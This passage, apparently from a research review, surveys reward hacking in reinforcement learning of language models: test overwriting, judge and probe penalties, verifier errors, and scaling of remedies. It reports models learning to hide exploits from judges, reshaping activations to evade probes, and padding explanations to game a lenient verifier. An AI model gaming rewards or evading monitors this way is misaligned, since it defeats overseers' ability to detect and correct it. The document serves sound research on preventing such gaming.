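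Screening with perfect labels failed for a different reason. The labels marked a program as an exploit only if it also failed to solve the problem. Correct programs that overwrote the tests stayed in the training data and were rewarded, so overwriting became more common anyway.

Easier problems delayed gaming by about 70 steps on average, as predicted by Prime Intellect's account, in which the task competes with gaming. Giving partial credit for each test passed delayed gaming only slightly, and that delay could be due to chance.

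### When the model learns to hide the exploit

The main danger of a penalty is that it rewards exploits the monitor misses. In the runs with a judge, the model increasingly surrounded its exploits with reassuring explanations. In the runs with a probe, the model first found exploits that the probe already missed, and later its internal activations changed so that the probe gave the same kind of program a lower score.

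Adding a second judge may not solve this. In the first three runs against the Qwen judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. A developer who relied on any of these judges to determine when exploits began would place the start too late, because the measured exploit rate falls both when the model stops using exploits and when it hides them.

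A model can learn to evade a probe even in a run that looks clean. In one run with a very sensitive probe, the model never adopted the exploit but still learned to lower the probe's scores. Afterwards, the probe detected only 48% of a fixed set of exploits, down from 89%.

The penalty can therefore be too weak or too strong. With weak or infrequent penalties, the exploit still increased the reward. When the researchers doubled the penalty and scaled it with the probe's score, 40% of runs stopped producing correct programs and wrote trivial or empty answers that the probe did not flag. Screening with a probe prevented the change in activations because it doesn't reward the model for lowering the probe's score, but some runs still found exploits the probe did not detect.

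Wong, Engels and Nanda then combined the more promising choices: a more sensitive monitor, easier problems, and either a stronger judge or screening with a probe. In a medical chat task, where the model could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, these combinations lowered the exploit rate by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biography task, the improved judge lowered it by 86 points, but the improved probe lowered it by only 9.

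*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an earlier workshop paper, reports more favorable results. Its best interventions matched the performance of models trained without a loophole, with no significant increase in gaming. In preliminary coding experiments, with three runs of 200 steps per intervention, a probe penalty prevented gaming altogether, but the probe had been trained on examples of the same exploit. A similar probe also suppressed gaming in the later experiments, although the model still learned to lower the probe's scores on new runs. The preliminary experiments also tested inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the exploit is acceptable and removes that instruction afterwards. This gave modest protection that varied greatly between runs. The later paper concludes that no intervention fully prevented gaming without some loss of performance.

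### Wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting

Any verifier makes mistakes, and a developer can often choose which kind to risk. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) compares the two kinds in a task where the true reward can be calculated exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks a software agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool involved and the agent's level of authorisation. The model must explain each decision by citing the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so a program can work out which features matter in each case.

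The true reward combines precision (the share of cited features that matter) with recall (the share of features needed for the decision that the model cites). One degraded verifier checks only whether the cited features are sufficient to determine the decision. Suppose that three features matter. An explanation that cites exactly those three has a precision and recall of 1 and scores 1. An explanation that cites eight, including those three, has a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, and scores 2 × 0.375 / 1.375 = 0.55. The degraded verifier gives both explanations full marks, so a model can exploit it by padding its explanations with irrelevant features.

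The researchers trained a 4B model for 150 steps against each verifier while recording the true reward of every rollout. The model started at 0.73.

| Verifier | Kind of error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | none | 0.84 and 0.91 |
| Sufficiency only | accepts padding | 0.67 and 0.64 |
| Recall only | accepts padding | 0.69 |
| Decision only | ignores the explanation | 0.71 |
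| Random mistakes on 5% of features | mostly too strict | 0.82 |
| Random mistakes on 15% of features | mostly too strict | 0.68 and 0.65 |
| Outdated rules | too strict | 0.88 and 0.84 |

Under the sufficiency check, the number of cited features moved outside the range seen in the other runs within the first third of training. In one run, the model's score under that check ended at 0.94 while its true reward fell to 0.67. With the verifier that checked only the decision, every rollout soon got full marks, so 137 of 150 steps had nothing to reinforce.

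The outdated rules did little harm because they still usually ranked better explanations above worse ones, and GRPO-style training depends on rankings within a group. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore measure a verifier's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two answers. They summarise the damage to the true reward as

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with a usable signal,

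where β is 1.81 for verifiers that score too generously on average and 0.77 for those that score too strictly. For a selection error of 0.2 and a usable signal in 60% of steps, the predicted damage is 0.22 for a generous verifier and 0.09 for a strict one. A generous verifier can reward a bad behaviour that the model can learn, while a strict one mostly wastes good examples.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The researchers repeated the experiment with different software and a second model, and the sufficiency check did some damage in all ten repeats. But the damage ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original runs, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. Generous verifiers again did more harm per unit of selection error. The estimated ratio was 3.2, but the margin of error runs from 1.0 to 10.5.

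A stricter reward isn't always safer either. Arunkumar and colleagues cite work by Mitsuhashi and colleagues in which randomly rejecting correct mathematics answers did more damage than randomly accepting wrong ones. The two results are compatible, because a model can't learn to trigger a random acceptance. A lenient reward becomes dangerous when it consistently favours something the model can produce, such as padding.

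A developer can measure selection error before training by giving the verifier pairs of answers whose quality is known. This requires someone to think of the relevant bad answers in advance. If the pairs include no padded explanations, the sufficiency check will look reliable even if it favors them.

### Carrying a setting to a larger model

Developers would like to tune these remedies on a small model and use the same settings on a large one. Few of the experiments test this:

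| Remedy | Where researchers tested it | What a larger model would need |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues | small simulated worlds, no neural network | a bound on the angle, which depends on the rewards and the environment |
| Outliers in the reward model | four language models | a new reference cluster and possibly a new threshold |
| EleutherAI's estimates | one 20B model, with fine-tuning in place of reinforcement learning | opening words from a copy of the larger model |
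| Penalties and screening | one 4B model | a new probe or recalibrated judge, and a new penalty |
| Stricter verifiers | two models, neither above 4B | a new test of which exploits the model can produce |

The self-internalisation gap has better evidence across model sizes than the other stopping signals, from 7B to 32B. It transfers relatively easily to a larger model because the developer looks for a peak in that model's own curve and doesn't need a threshold from the smaller one.

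Wu and Tang's method, Advantage Modification, changes the training signal by building a penalty for gaming into the advantage that GRPO calculates for each rollout. They tested an additive and a multiplicative version on the task whose tests the model can overwrite. They used the same procedure for Qwen3 4B and 8B, so the two sizes can be compared directly.

| Version | Exploit rate, 4B | Exploit rate, 8B | Problems solved, 4B | Problems solved, 8B |
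|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 79.0% | 75.2% | 11.5% | 14.0% |
| Additive | 47.9% | 44.0% | 13.2% | 16.2% |
| Multiplicative | 18.1% | 16.0% | 20.1% | 24.5% |

The multiplicative version worked about equally well at both sizes, which suggests that a developer could keep using it after doubling a model's parameter count. These are final results, so they don't show whether the penalty delayed the start of the exploit or only limited its spread. They also provide little evidence about whether it would work on a model a hundred times larger than 4B.

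Deng and colleagues covered a larger gap in model size when they used a simulator fitted to a 0.6B model to order the training problems for a 4B model. But the simulator also needed the 4B model's starting frequencies, so the ordering depended partly on the larger model.

The break-even calculation for monitors shows why a setting copied unchanged from one model can fail on a larger or smaller one. If a larger model solves 60% of the problems and a smaller one 20%, honest programming is the better strategy for the larger model when the monitor is just over 70% accurate, but for the smaller one only when it is more than 90% accurate. The same penalty would then work better at the larger size. But developers usually give larger models harder problems, which removes this advantage, and a more capable model may also be better at fooling the monitor. Wong, Engels and Nanda warn that larger models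 may behave in more sophisticated ways than their 4B model did.

Greater competence can also make a harmless flaw harmful. Arunkumar and colleagues gave their second model, Phi-3.5-mini, more preparatory training without changing its number of parameters. Its starting true reward rose from 0.67 to 0.76, and the damage from the sufficiency check rose from 0.02, which could have been chance, to 0.09. A pilot with a weaker model would have made this verifier look safe.
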